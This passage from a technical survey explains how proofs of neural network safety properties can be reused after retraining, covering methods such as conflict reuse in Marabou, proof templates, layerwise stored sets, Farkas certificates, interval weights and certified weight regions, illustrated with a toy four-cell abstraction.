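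Yang, Chi and colleagues report that DeepInc is faster than solving from scratch in most cases when the change to the network is small, and faster by several orders of magnitude in some cases where the property holds both before and after the change. Where it was slower, they found evidence that a small change in the weights had substantially changed the network's behaviour, which made the new problem harder. This fits the random-change experiments with IVAN. The value of reuse depends on how much the network's behaviour has changed, which the size of the weight change indicates only roughly.

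The same paper also considers restricting the update itself. Repairing a network that violates one property may break others that used to hold. Yang, Chi and colleagues therefore limit the rate at which the repair may change the weights, so that most of the other properties are likely to survive, and use DeepInc to check that the repair worked. Their repaired networks kept more of the other properties than those from the methods they compared against. Someone who fine-tunes a dynamics model could limit the weight changes for the same reason, though the model would fit the new data somewhat less well.

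### Why learned conflicts do not survive retraining

Logic solvers save a great deal of time by recording each combination of choices that turns out to be impossible, called a conflict, and never trying it again. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) adds this technique to the Marabou verifier. Here, a conflict is a set of neuron on/off states that cannot occur together in any violation of the query. Marabou keeps the conflicts from one query and passes them to a separate logic solver during later queries. Marabou still computes bounds for each case first. If the bounds do not settle the case, the logic solver may be able to use the stored conflicts to discard it without splitting it further.

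Keeping the conflicts as well after retraining would be unsound. Unlike a split, a conflict is a claim that a case contains no violation, and whether that claim is true depends on the weights.

The old proof for the toy network gives two conflicts for the query on M, one ruling out a violation with the second neuron off and the other ruling it out with the neuron on. Both are valid for the old weights. Suppose the number then changes to −1.9 and the verifier keeps both conflicts. The neuron is either off or on for every input, so the logic solver immediately reports that no violation is possible. The graph therefore still has no transition from M to H, even though x = 1.9 now gives an output of 2.1, which is inside the unsafe cell.

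Elsaleh and colleagues rule this out in their definitions. They allow a query to inherit conflicts only if it refines the earlier one, which requires three things:

- both queries are about the same network
- the new input region lies inside the old one
- the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old one.

Any input that violated the new query with the neurons in the listed states would also violate the old query with the neurons in the same states, and the conflict means that no such input exists. This proof fails if the weights change, because the same input can then produce a different output and put the neurons in different states. Elsaleh and colleagues describe IVAN and Olive as methods for networks that change and their own as a method for a fixed network.

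Spare room in the old proof of one case doesn't guarantee that its conflict still holds after retraining, because inputs can move between cases. At x = 1.6, changing the parameter from −1.5 to −1.7 turns the second neuron off, so the old bound for the off case never covered that input. Reusing the conflict is safe only if the drift is smaller than the spare room in every case the input might have come from. If that is true of all the cases, the whole query passes the margin test and the conflicts aren't needed.

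The sound alternative is to recheck each conflict on the new weights, with one bounding call, before using it. In the current version of the Marabou method, this would have no advantage over replaying the tree. Each conflict lists all the splits on the way to a closed case, so rechecking the conflicts of a finished proof means bounding the same leaves again.

Shorter conflicts would be more useful. If only three of the 12 splits on a path were needed for the contradiction, a conflict listing only those three would rule out every case that contains them, and one recheck could replace many. Elsaleh and colleagues leave the search for minimal conflicts to future work because it requires extra analysis.

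A project at POSTECH, a South Korean university, is working on this kind of shortening. The project's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* describes a database of implications between neurons, drawn from cases that earlier proofs closed. For example, if neuron 5 in layer 1 is on and neuron 1 in layer 3 is off, then neuron 7 in layer 5 cannot be on. The raw implications are too specific to be of much use, so the framework first reduces each to the part that caused the contradiction. As of October 2025, the project had settled the definitions but was still working out how to do this reduction efficiently, and had reported no experiments.

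The project is meant for networks that resemble each other, so an implication from a proof about one network may be used in a proof about another with different weights. As in the toy example, the implication may be false for the new weights. Before using it to skip a case, a verifier would have to prove it again or show that the update is too small to affect it.

### Reuse between queries on the same weights

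Conflicts can still speed up the work that follows an update, because all the queries about the new model share the same weights. Splitting a cell in two gives two queries that each refine the original one, so both can reuse its conflicts. If several cells are doubtful successors of q, a program can first check whether the model can reach any of them from q. If the answer is yes or the verifier runs out of time, the conflicts learned during that check remain valid when the program checks each cell separately.

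Elsaleh and colleagues tested three uses of this kind:

| Task | Without conflict reuse | With conflict reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the input region, 491 queries about a spacecraft | 84.1 seconds on average, 489 solved | 43.9 seconds, 491 solved |
| Finding how much a digit image can change before its class does, 1,000 images | 315.6 seconds on average, 160 solved | 233.5 seconds, 185 solved |
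| Finding which pixels determine a prediction, 70 traffic signs | 848.5 pixels left on average | 844.2 pixels left |

The speedups for the first two tasks are 1.92 and 1.35. In the third, both versions ran for a fixed time, and the one with reuse reached nearly the same final result somewhat sooner. The traffic-sign figures cover only the 70 of 1,000 images that had conflicts to reuse.

The spacecraft task is the most relevant to dynamics models. The system has four state dimensions, and the queries check a Lyapunov certificate, a function whose decrease along trajectories proves that the spacecraft reaches its docking position safely. The certificate is itself a neural network. Whenever the verifier finds a counterexample, the procedure adds it to the training data and retrains the certificate. The procedure reuses a region's conflicts in the smaller regions inside it, but does not carry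 any over to the retrained certificate. Conflict reuse could not have helped with 189 of the 680 queries in the full run, because those needed no splitting.

Trees have no such restriction, so a program can reuse them between queries that do not refine each other. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies IVAN's idea to a series of different queries about one network, using the leaves of one proof as the starting cases for the next. In an abstraction, the program could reuse a cell's tree for an adjacent cell, because the two have many neurons in the same state and the neurons worth splitting on are probably similar. After an update, the proof for a cell that never needed a tree before could then start from one the program has just replayed for a neighbouring cell. Nobody appears to have tested this on a dynamics model, but it does not risk soundness, because the verifier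 computes every bound from the new weights.

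## Can a proof be stored at an inner layer so that it carries over?

A proof stored at an inner layer carries over unchanged if retraining changes only the layers before it. If later layers change, the verifier must recheck the stored part, but one check can serve many queries. In published tests, mostly on image classifiers, this kind of reuse typically makes verification one to two times as fast.

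### Two halves of one proof

Cut the network after layer k. The first k layers, the head, turn a state into hidden activations, and the remaining layers, the tail, turn those activations into an output. Now choose a set S of activations and prove two things:

- the head sends every state in the cell into S
- the tail sends every point of S to an allowed output.

Together, these statements settle the verification query. The second statement doesn't involve the cell, so it can be reused for any other query with the same allowed outputs. For each new query, the verifier passes the cell through the head and checks that the result lies in S.

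| Layers that change | What to prove again | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to layer k | Each cell's activations lie in S | S leads to allowed outputs |
| After layer k | S leads to allowed outputs, once per stored set | Each cell's activations lie in S |
| Both | Both halves | Neither, though S is still worth trying |

The earlier four-cell network has hidden activations h₁ = x and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and its tail computes 0.5h₁ − 0.3h₂ + 0.22. To prove that a state below 0.5 stays below 0.5, let S be the set of activations with h₁ between 0 and 0.55 and h₂ between 0 and 0.1. The largest output on S is 0.275 + 0.22 = 0.495, so the tail maps every activation in S to a state below 0.5. The activations of q₁ and q₂ all lie in S, so this proves the property for both cells.

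Suppose retraining changes the 0.5 inside the ReLU to 0.45. On q₂, h₂ reaches 0.05, which is still inside S, so the tail does not need to be checked again. If retraining instead raises the constant 0.22 to 0.245, the outputs from S reach 0.52 and the tail proof fails, although the safety claim is still true. Shrinking S to h₁ ≤ 0.5 lowers the maximum output to 0.495, and both cells still fit inside S. With a constant of 0.26, no choice of S works because the claim is false.

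A large S therefore tolerates bigger changes in the early layers, and a small S tolerates bigger changes in the late ones.

### Shared certificates

The idea of reusing such sets comes from work on a single, unchanged network. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, applied it to image classifiers, where one image can require hundreds of similar queries. For example, a 2 × 2 patch fits in 729 positions on a 28 × 28 image, and for each position the verifier has to prove that no change to the covered pixels alters the predicted class.

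They call the stored set a template and make it as follows:

1. Use binary search to find the largest amount by which all pixels can change at once while the verifier can still prove the class.
2. Take the resulting enclosure at layer k and put a box around it. Checking whether another set fits inside a box takes only two comparisons per neuron.
3. The box is larger than the enclosure, so the tail proof may now fail. If it does, shrink the box until the proof succeeds.

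On a digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons, a template at layer 2 and another at layer 3 settled 94% of the patch queries, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.10 seconds. On a similar network for photographs of objects, only about a third of the queries matched a template. Speedups ranged from 1.2 to 2 times for patches, and from 1.6 to 2.9 times for small changes in rotation, contrast and brightness.

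Adding templates can make the method slower. Using four templates per layer instead of one raised the match rate on the digits from 94.1% to 95.0%, but it also raised the time to 3.49 seconds, which is longer than with no templates.

### Templates for changed weights

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended templates to changed weights with a tool called FANC. FANC runs an image through the original network and grows a box around the activations at layer k for as long as the proof for the layers after k succeeds. When the weights change, it runs the same image through the new network and compares the two sets of activations to guess which few dimensions of the box need widening.

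FANC then proves the tail half again for the adjusted box, using the new weights, so a bad guess can waste time but can't make the result unsound.

The queries covered patches, changes to a few pixels, rotation and brightness. On networks quantized to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, the median speedup was 1.55 and the largest was 4.1. On networks with 10% to 90% of their weights pruned, which were tested only on patches, the median was 1.48 and the largest was 2.8. These figures may be too optimistic for a retrained dynamics model, because retraining on new data is meant to change a network's behaviour, while quantization and pruning are meant to preserve it.

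Research has since moved on. IVAN followed in 2023 and reuses branch-and-bound proofs instead of templates. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, returned to templates to find out when they help, again on unchanged networks. In their model, if every layer takes equally long to process,

speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, ρ is the share of queries that match a template, and c is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of the time for full verification. Even if every query matched and the templates took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed L/k. With seven layers and a template at layer 2, that limit is 3.5.

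Das and colleagues tested 48 combinations of network, dataset, query generator and verifier. A fixed policy of always placing one template at layers 2 and 3 slowed verification by up to 14% when few queries matched. Their tool, FastCert, tries templates on 200 sample queries per image and uses them only at layers where they should save time. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average. On one digit network, templates matched 0.5% of queries under the fixed policy, which was slower than using no templates. FastCert found layers where templates matched 89% of queries, giving a speedup of 1.17.

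Templates worked best on networks trained to make robustness easy to prove. Match rates on networks with ordinary training ranged from zero on photographs to over 90% on digits. Engineers usually train dynamics models for accuracy alone, so a similar trial on sample cells would be a sensible first step.

The template's position also matters in a small dynamics model. In the cart-and-pole network, about 97% of the weights lie between the two hidden layers, so a template after the first hidden layer would skip nearly all of the computation, while one after the second would skip almost none. But Das and colleagues found that first-layer templates usually match the fewest queries.

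### A stored set at every layer

Cheng and Yan divide the proof at every layer. The old proof supplies sets S₁ to Sₙ such that each layer sends one set into the next and every point of Sₙ is a safe output. After fine-tuning, the network is still safe if:

- the new first layer sends every input into S₁
- each new middle layer sends Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁
- the new last layer sends Sₙ₋₁ to safe outputs.

Each check involves only one layer, so all of them can run in parallel. A verifier can also leave out some of the sets and check several layers together, which makes each check harder but more likely to succeed. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed check doesn't mean the network is unsafe.

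The old sets can remain valid because fast methods usually make them much larger than necessary. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, simple interval bounds put a neuron's value between 0 and 12. When the input region grows slightly, the same method gives an upper bound of 12.4, which is outside the old set. An exact calculation over the two layers involved gives a maximum of 6.2, well inside it. Exact methods are too slow for a large network but can handle two layers.

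If one layer's outputs no longer fit inside its old set, the verifier can enlarge that set and pass it forward through the new layers. Once the result falls inside the old set for a later layer, the rest of the old proof applies. If this never happens, the verifier has to check whether any real input reaches the part it added. In the worst case, the outputs no longer fit at the first layer and none of the old proof can be reused.

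Cheng and Yan's Lipschitz condition applies when the inputs change but the weights do not. If the Lipschitz constant is ℓ and every new input is within κ of an old one, the outputs extend at most ℓκ beyond the old output set. With ℓ = 100 and κ = 0.02, an output range of 1 to 8 grows to at most −1 to 10, which is still safe if the limits are −10 and 10. When the weights change too, Cheng and Yan propose applying the condition to the old simplified network, provided it still covers the new network.

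They tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera, using a network that turns each image into a point for the car to steer towards. They verified only the layers after the convolutional ones and kept the convolutional weights fixed during fine-tuning. In four tests, rechecking after fine-tuning took between 4% and 38% of the original time, and the safety property held every time. These figures count only the slowest subproblem, as if all the subproblems ran in parallel. The network was split into two parts, so a single processor could need up to twice as long.

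Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, constrain retraining to keep the stored sets valid. They keep a range for every neuron and add a few inputs from each verified region, labeled by the old network, to the new training data. They also penalize weight changes that exceed what the ranges allow. If a range still fails to hold, they use Craig interpolation to try to replace it with a looser condition that the earlier layers guarantee and that is still enough for the rest of the proof. They also adjust weights where necessary to restore the proof.

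This preserved every verified property on models for four datasets, including aircraft collision avoidance and digits, and accuracy often remained high. However, the digit example has only 25 stored proofs, whereas the cart-and-pole abstraction has 384,000 pairs of cell and input. Preserving that many proofs could leave the weights little freedom to fit new data.

### Certificates made of multipliers

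A proof can also end in a short list of numbers. In a branch-and-bound proof based on linear constraints, each closed case is a set of constraints with no solution. Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains the variables. Farkas' lemma states that they have no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with

yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each constraint by its number and adding the results cancels the variables and leaves the impossible statement 0 ≤ (a negative number). Anyone can check this with simple arithmetic, without trusting the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that stores the whole proof as a tree with such a certificate at each leaf.

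In the toy network from the first section, consider the case where the second neuron is off. The output is then x + 0.2, so an output of 2 or more needs x ≥ 1.8, but the neuron is off only for x ≤ 1.5. The two constraints are

x ≤ 1.5 and −x ≤ −1.8.

With multipliers 1 and 1, they add up to 0 ≤ −0.3. The table shows what three separate updates do to this certificate.

| Update | New constraints | Sum with old multipliers | Sum with adjusted multipliers |
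|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 in the second neuron becomes −1.7 | x ≤ 1.7, −x ≤ −1.8 | 0 ≤ −0.1, still a proof | not needed |
| First neuron's output weight goes from 1 to 1.1 | x ≤ 1.5, −1.1x ≤ −1.8 | −0.1x ≤ −0.3, x does not cancel | 0 ≤ −0.15 with 1.1 and 1 |
| The same weight goes from 1 to 1.3 | x ≤ 1.5, −1.3x ≤ −1.8 | −0.3x ≤ −0.3, x does not cancel | 0 ≤ 0.15 with 1.3 and 1, no proof |

The first update changes only b, so the variables still cancel. The other updates change A. By Farkas' lemma, suitable new multipliers exist exactly when the new constraints still have no solution. In the last row, the constraints do have a solution, since x = 1.5 now gives an output of 2.15.

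Old multipliers sometimes work even when the variables don't cancel. In the second row, −0.1x ≤ −0.3 means x is at least 3, which is a contradiction because the cell M ends at 2.

A simple repair would keep the constraints with nonzero multipliers and solve for new values that make the variables cancel. If none of the new values is negative and yᵀb is still below zero, the certificate is valid again. Otherwise, the verifier has to search for new multipliers with a linear program. (This procedure follows from the lemma and is not a published method.)

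Repair is harder in a deep network because some of the constraints come from earlier proofs. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), the final contradiction comes from z₁ ≤ 1/4, z₂ ≤ 1/4 and z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12, with all three multipliers equal to 1. The first two are bounds on neurons, and each has its own certificate. If retraining raised both bounds to 0.29, the contradiction would still hold, because their sum, 0.58, is less than 7/12. But a verifier would first have to prove the new bounds, working forward from the input.

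CROWN's slopes are easier to reuse because they stay sound for any weights. In the toy network, when −1.5 changes to −1.7, reusing α = ½ gives a bound of 1.9 on the outputs of M, which again proves the query without a split. When it changes to −1.9, the bound is 2.1 and the proof correctly fails.

Repairing stored Farkas multipliers after retraining appears to be largely untested. Kern and Teuber offer it as a student project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in *Proof Certificates for Neural Network Retraining*. They ask whether a certificate can be changed to fit the new network, whether parts of a broken certificate can be reused, and whether a certificate can guide retraining so that the certificate stays valid. Pham and Sun have tried guiding retraining in this way, but with ranges for neurons instead of multipliers.

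DeepInc, described in the previous section, comes closest to repair because it rearranges the new equations to match an old contradiction, which in effect recomputes the multipliers.

Certificates may also help shorten the learned conflicts from the previous section, because a constraint with multiplier zero is not used in the contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* suggests using certificates to derive conflicts, and *PICID* (2025) develops this kind of learning from proofs.

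### One stored set for many cells

Neighbouring cells share a boundary, so their hidden activations overlap, and one stored set could be used for a group of cells. This application to abstractions is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it on a dynamics model.

The closest published experiment is in an appendix by Fischer and colleagues. They built templates from training images of digits and used them on other images. With up to 25 templates per digit and layer, about 61% of the queries on those other images matched a template, but the total time fell only from 292 to 241 seconds.

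Templates are also hard to share between cells of an abstraction because a template works only for queries with compatible allowed outputs, and different cells usually have different successors. Suppose a four-dimensional grid is divided into blocks of two cells per dimension, so that 16 cells share each template. If the model roughly preserves sizes, the outputs of one cell touch about two cells per dimension, or 16 in all, while the outputs of a whole block touch about three per dimension, or 81. Giving every cell the block's successors would make the successor lists about five times longer and the graph much less precise.

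Sharing is better suited to a single condition that applies to many cells, such as "the next state stays in the winning set". If an update changes only the layers after the stored sets, blocks of 16 cells would reduce the tail checks for the cart and pole from 384,000 to 24,000. This would preserve a simple safety guarantee without updating the successor lists. The blocks would probably have to be smaller near the edge of the winning set.

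A set that covers more cells also has looser bounds. Das and colleagues attribute low match rates partly to neurons that could be either on or off. A template must allow for every such neuron in all the queries it covers, and each one loosens the tail bounds. A neuron can also be on throughout one query and off throughout another, which makes it uncertain in the shared template. Das and colleagues saw no such cases among queries about the same image, but in an abstraction this happens wherever a neuron switches at a cell boundary. In the four-cell network, the ReLU is off throughout q₂ and on throughout q₃, so it is uncertain in any box that covers both.

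For a block of neighbouring cells, sharing a set is much like verifying one larger cell. An inner layer would add to this benefit by grouping distant cells that have similar activations. Fischer and colleagues found that similar images grow closer together as they pass through a classifier, which they attribute to the network turning pixels into high-level concepts. A dynamics model usually has to keep different states apart to predict where each goes next, so its later layers may bring far fewer queries together.

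## Can one proof cover a whole range of weights?

One proof can cover a range of weights if the verifier treats each weight as an interval instead of a single number. The proof then holds for every network whose weights lie inside the intervals. After an update, a program only has to check that each weight is still inside its interval. The set of all weights covered by such a proof is called a certified weight region.

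Wide weight intervals make the bounds loose, so the regions of weights that one proof can cover tend to be small. An engineer can widen the region by accepting a less precise abstraction, or keep the weights inside a small region during training.

### Networks whose weights are intervals

Ordinary bound propagation multiplies a fixed weight by an interval of activations. If the weight is also an interval, the product ranges from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The verifier adds these ranges over all of a neuron's inputs, adds the bias interval, and applies the ReLU to both endpoints of the result.

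Suppose a single neuron computes ReLU(wx − 3), with x between 1 and 3. If w = 2, then wx lies between 2 and 6, so the output lies between 0 and 3. If w can be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, then wx lies between 1.9 and 6.3, so the output lies between 0 and 3.3.

An abstraction built from the interval network's enclosures is sound for any weights inside the intervals, because each enclosure contains every output that those weights can produce. This argument applies to each time step separately, so the abstraction remains sound even if the weights change between steps, as they do when a robot learns while it moves, as long as they stay inside their intervals.

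The four-cell network from earlier computes f(x) = 0.5x + b − 0.3·ReLU(x − 0.5). The table compares the graph for b = 0.22 with one that covers every b from 0.195 to 0.245.

| Cell | b = 0.22 | b from 0.195 to 0.245 |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | [0.22, 0.345] → q₁, q₂ | [0.195, 0.37] → q₁, q₂ |
| q₂ | [0.345, 0.47] → q₂ | [0.32, 0.495] → q₂ |
| q₃ | [0.47, 0.52] → q₂, q₃ | [0.445, 0.545] → q₂, q₃ |
| q₄ | [0.52, 0.57] → q₃ | [0.495, 0.595] → q₂, q₃ |

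The second graph has an extra arrow from q₄ to q₂. The model makes this move when b = 0.195 but not when b = 0.22, and a graph that covers both values has to include it. The graph still proves that a state below 0.5 stays below 0.5. If the range of b went up to 0.26, q₂ would gain an arrow to q₃ and the proof would fail for the whole range, including values of b for which the claim is true.

These enclosures are exact because only one weight varies. In a deep network they can be much too wide.

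The check after an update takes very little computation. For the cart and pole, it means comparing each of about 68,000 weights with the two endpoints of its range, once for the whole abstraction. It doesn't require a drift bound for any cell.

### A motion predictor that keeps learning

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) tested interval weights on a network that learns while in use. The network predicts a person's velocities at the next three time steps from those at the last three. Each velocity has three components, so there are nine inputs and nine outputs. The network has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

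The property covers inputs whose components lie between −1 and 1 and change by less than 0.1 from step to step. For these inputs, the predicted components must stay between −5 and 5 and change by less than 10, though the first condition already implies the second. The verifier divides the input region into 250 pieces and bounds the output on each.

The experiment runs for 100 time steps, with one training update per step that changes the weights by about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A standard verifier would divide the region again after every update. Wei and Liu first keep the old pieces and recompute only the bounds. They then add interval weights, with each interval extending around a weight by five times the largest one-step change, or about 0.0025, in each direction. The old result applies as long as every weight stays inside its interval. When a weight leaves its interval, the verifier builds new intervals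 around the current weights.

If only the last layer changes, the verifier can also store the ranges of the last hidden layer and start from them. Coverage in the table is the share of randomly sampled inputs that lie in a piece with a completed proof. Times are averages per step.

| Method | All layers change | Only the last layer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 11.55 s, 93.70% covered | 11.40 s, 94.38% covered |
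| Keep the pieces | 3.90 s, 93.67% | 3.94 s, 93.69% |
| Keep the pieces, with interval weights | 0.43 s, 93.14% | 0.38 s, 93.67% |
| Keep the pieces, with stored hidden ranges | – | 0.47 s, 93.69% |
| All three | – | 0.12 s, 93.67% |

When all layers change, verification with interval weights is nine times faster than when the verifier only keeps the pieces, and coverage falls by about half a percentage point. If the average times include building new intervals, the speedup suggests that each set of intervals lasted about nine steps. Each set is certain to last at least five, because the intervals are five times as wide as the largest step. On an image classifier, keeping the pieces cut verification time from 74.8 seconds to 24.3, and interval weights cut it to 7.8.

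Building new intervals can take longer than the time between updates, so Wei and Liu propose computing the next set in the background while the current one is still valid. They also tried widths of up to 20 times the one-step change and found that five times was a good compromise, because it gave most of the time saving and barely reduced coverage. The benefit shrinks when the weights change faster.

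The experiment is easier than maintaining an abstraction, partly because the weight changes are tiny. Retraining for 1,000 steps of this size could move a weight by up to 0.5 if every step went in the same direction, 200 times as far as the intervals allow. The results therefore apply to a model that adapts gradually, but they provide little evidence about one that engineers retrain for hours before checking it again.

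The other is that the output limits are wide. If a neuron has 100 inputs with activations of up to 1, weight intervals of ±0.0025 can add 0.25 of uncertainty in each direction. That may not matter when the limit is 5, but it would add many arrows to a grid whose cells are 0.1 wide. Even with the wide limits, about 6% of the inputs had no proof. In an abstraction, cells without a proof would need extra arrows.

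### Boxes of weights in Bayesian models

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. This distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that explain the training data well. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) use such a network as a dynamics model and divide its state space into cells. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region.

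The method starts at the goal and works backwards in time. For each cell q and each time step, it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and turn it into a box by allowing a fixed margin around every weight.
2. Pass the cell through the network together with the box and the range of inputs the controller may choose there. Then widen the result to allow for noise.
3. Keep the box if, from every cell that the result touches, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least v.
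4. Repeat for more samples, then find the total posterior probability P of all the boxes kept, without counting overlaps twice.

The lower bound for the cell is then v·ηⁿ·P, where n is the number of state dimensions and η is the probability that the noise in one dimension stays within its allowance. Wicker and colleagues use η = 0.99. For example, with that η and n = 4, v = 0.9 and P = 0.8, the bound is about 0.69.

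Each retained box is a small region of weights certified for one cell. With any weights in the box, the model moves every state in that cell to cells with a known chance of success, as long as the noise stays within its allowed limits.

The guarantees were quite loose at first. For a simulated hovercraft starting near the goal, all 100 test trajectories succeeded, but the average certified probability was only 0.67. It rose to 0.97 when Wicker and colleagues optimised the controller for the bound itself. For a puck sliding on a plane, the same optimisation raised the certified probability from 0.44 to 0.96 and the share of successful trajectories from 0.74 to 0.99. In a one-step test on a car with 25 state dimensions, wider boxes improved the bound because they contained more of the posterior. Wicker and colleagues warn that making the boxes too wide loosens the enclosures.

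The extended version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), reports that on the hardest benchmark, optimised controllers gave more than four times as many certifiable states as controllers learned only from data. The method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning environments. The model draws new weights at every time step, so the guarantee applies to a system whose weights vary along a trajectory, much like the interval abstraction above.

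These guarantees hold only for the posterior used to compute them, but parts of the proof could be reused after retraining. The following procedure is derived from the definitions and is not a published method. Suppose the program stores every box of weights it has tried for a cell, together with the enclosure of the outputs. Each enclosure is correct for all weights in its box, however likely they are.

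If retraining produces a single weight vector, the program looks for a stored box that contains it. If it finds one for cell q, the stored enclosure gives a sound successor list for q without another pass through the network. If retraining produces a new posterior, the program recomputes the probability of each box and repeats the backward calculation with the stored enclosures, which also needs no passes through the network if the controller has not changed.

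A new weight vector may not lie in any stored box. Suppose the weights have independent Gaussian distributions, and the new weights are another draw from them. For the 68,000 weights of the cart-and-pole network, a box centred on an earlier draw would have to extend six standard deviations in each direction to have about a one-in-five chance of containing the new draw. A box that wide would probably give useless enclosures. Fine-tuning starts from the current weights and may change them only slightly, so a box around those weights is a better choice.

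### Keeping every update inside a proved region

Instead of checking whether new weights are still in the region, engineers can prevent them from leaving it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute what they call a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region T of weight space that contains the current weights and satisfies

expected error of the network with weights θ′ ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T.

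The expectation is over the data distribution of the original task. The error can be any suitable measure of failure, and their experiments use one minus accuracy.

A region containing only the current weights satisfies the definition but allows no learning, so they look for the largest region they can find. Searching over all shapes is intractable. They therefore use boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and bound the error with interval arithmetic. To speed this up, they store each interval as a centre and a radius. For a weight w ± r and an activation z ± s, the product lies within

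wz ± (|w|s + r|z| + rs).

This can be slightly looser than comparing the four endpoint products. For the neuron above, it gives a range of 1.7 to 6.3 for wx instead of 1.9 to 6.3. But a computer can apply it to a whole layer with four ordinary matrix multiplications.

The search for a large box has two competing aims, since widening the intervals also raises the bound on the error. The method combines them in one expression,

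size of T + λ·(δ − error bound over T),

and alternates between two kinds of step. One changes the widths to increase the expression. The other raises the multiplier λ if the error bound is above δ and lowers it otherwise. This is a primal-dual method, and λ acts as a price on error. The search may end slightly outside the limit, so the program computes the bound once more for the final box and issues a certificate based on that.

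The four-cell network shows what such a box looks like. Let a be the slope, currently 0.5, and suppose we want every state below 0.5 to stay there. The largest output on q₁ and q₂ is 0.5a + b, now 0.47, so the increases in a and b must satisfy

0.5·(increase in a) + (increase in b) < 0.03.

If we measure the box by the product of these two increases, the largest box lets a rise by almost 0.03 and b by almost 0.015, with each using half of the available 0.03. The harmless update to b = 0.245 lies outside this box because the box has to leave room for a to rise at the same time. The weight −0.3 has no effect on states below 0.5, so widening its interval can make the box as large as we like without giving a or b any more room.

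Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same problem in real networks. Their boxes were still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the ones that best allowed the network to learn a second task appeared early. They think the later iterations mainly widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output. Their program therefore saves boxes at intervals during the search and chooses among them when training on the next task.

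Once the box exists, training can use any algorithm. After each step, the program resets any weight outside the box to the limit it passed. If b may not exceed 0.235 and a step raises it to 0.245, the program sets it to 0.235. For a series of tasks, the program computes a box for each task and keeps the weights inside the intersection of the boxes. Pham and Sun's approach, described earlier, constrains the ranges of neurons rather than weights.

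### How much the constrained networks learned

The main tests used ten classes of images, divided into five tasks of two classes each, which the networks learned one after another. Average accuracy on handwritten digits and on photographs was generally competitive with methods that discourage forgetting but guarantee nothing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on text features from large language models, first on one hate-speech dataset and then on others. The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the first dataset, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the second.

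One experiment shows how restrictive the region can be. After learning two digits, a small convolutional network had to learn two more without any label saying which pair an image came from. With its weights confined to an ordinary box, its accuracy on the new pair was only 0.20. The accuracy rose to 0.39 when only the weights that mattered least for the old digits were allowed to vary.

A sample of data from the new task helped much more. The program used it to rank the weights by their importance to that task, froze the least important 82.5%, and gave the rest as much room to change as possible. Accuracy rose to 0.73, though it varied a lot between runs. In the four-cell example, this would mean giving b more room and a less. If b may rise by 0.025 and a by almost 0.01, the update to 0.245 fits in the box. Engineers usually have the new recordings before they start retraining a dynamics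 model, so they could shape the box this way.

Computing the region for the first task took about 13 seconds. In the timing test, training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the network meets an accuracy target, took 70 seconds.

An abstraction needs a guarantee for every state in a cell, but these certificates cover only average accuracy. That average is also estimated from a sample. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 99% confidence from 1,000 test points, the worst accuracy on those points must be about 94.8%. Certifying an abstraction would require passing each whole cell through the interval network, as Wicker and colleagues do, and checking that every cell meets its condition.

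### SafeAdapt and the worst state

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) comes closer to this requirement. It applies locally invariant domains to reinforcement learning policies, the networks that choose an agent's actions. The agent has learned one task safely and must adapt to another without becoming unsafe on the first.

The method needs a rule that identifies which actions could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method lists every state where at least one action is unsafe and requires the policy to choose a safe action in each of them, not just on average.

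The safe-or-unsafe condition has no useful gradient, so the search for the box of weights uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(M + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1), so the most likely action is safe. The program finds a large box in which this holds for every listed state, and projects the policy back into the box after each training step.

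In the Frozen Lake test, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, and the holes move when the task changes. The table gives averages over ten runs. The penalty method, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to important weights but sets no limit on how much those weights can change.

| Training on the new task | Critical states handled safely, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Success rate, new task |
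|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a second environment, where the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt earned the same reward on the new task as unconstrained training. On a larger 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, its success rate on the new task fell to 0.88, while the other two methods still reached 1.00.

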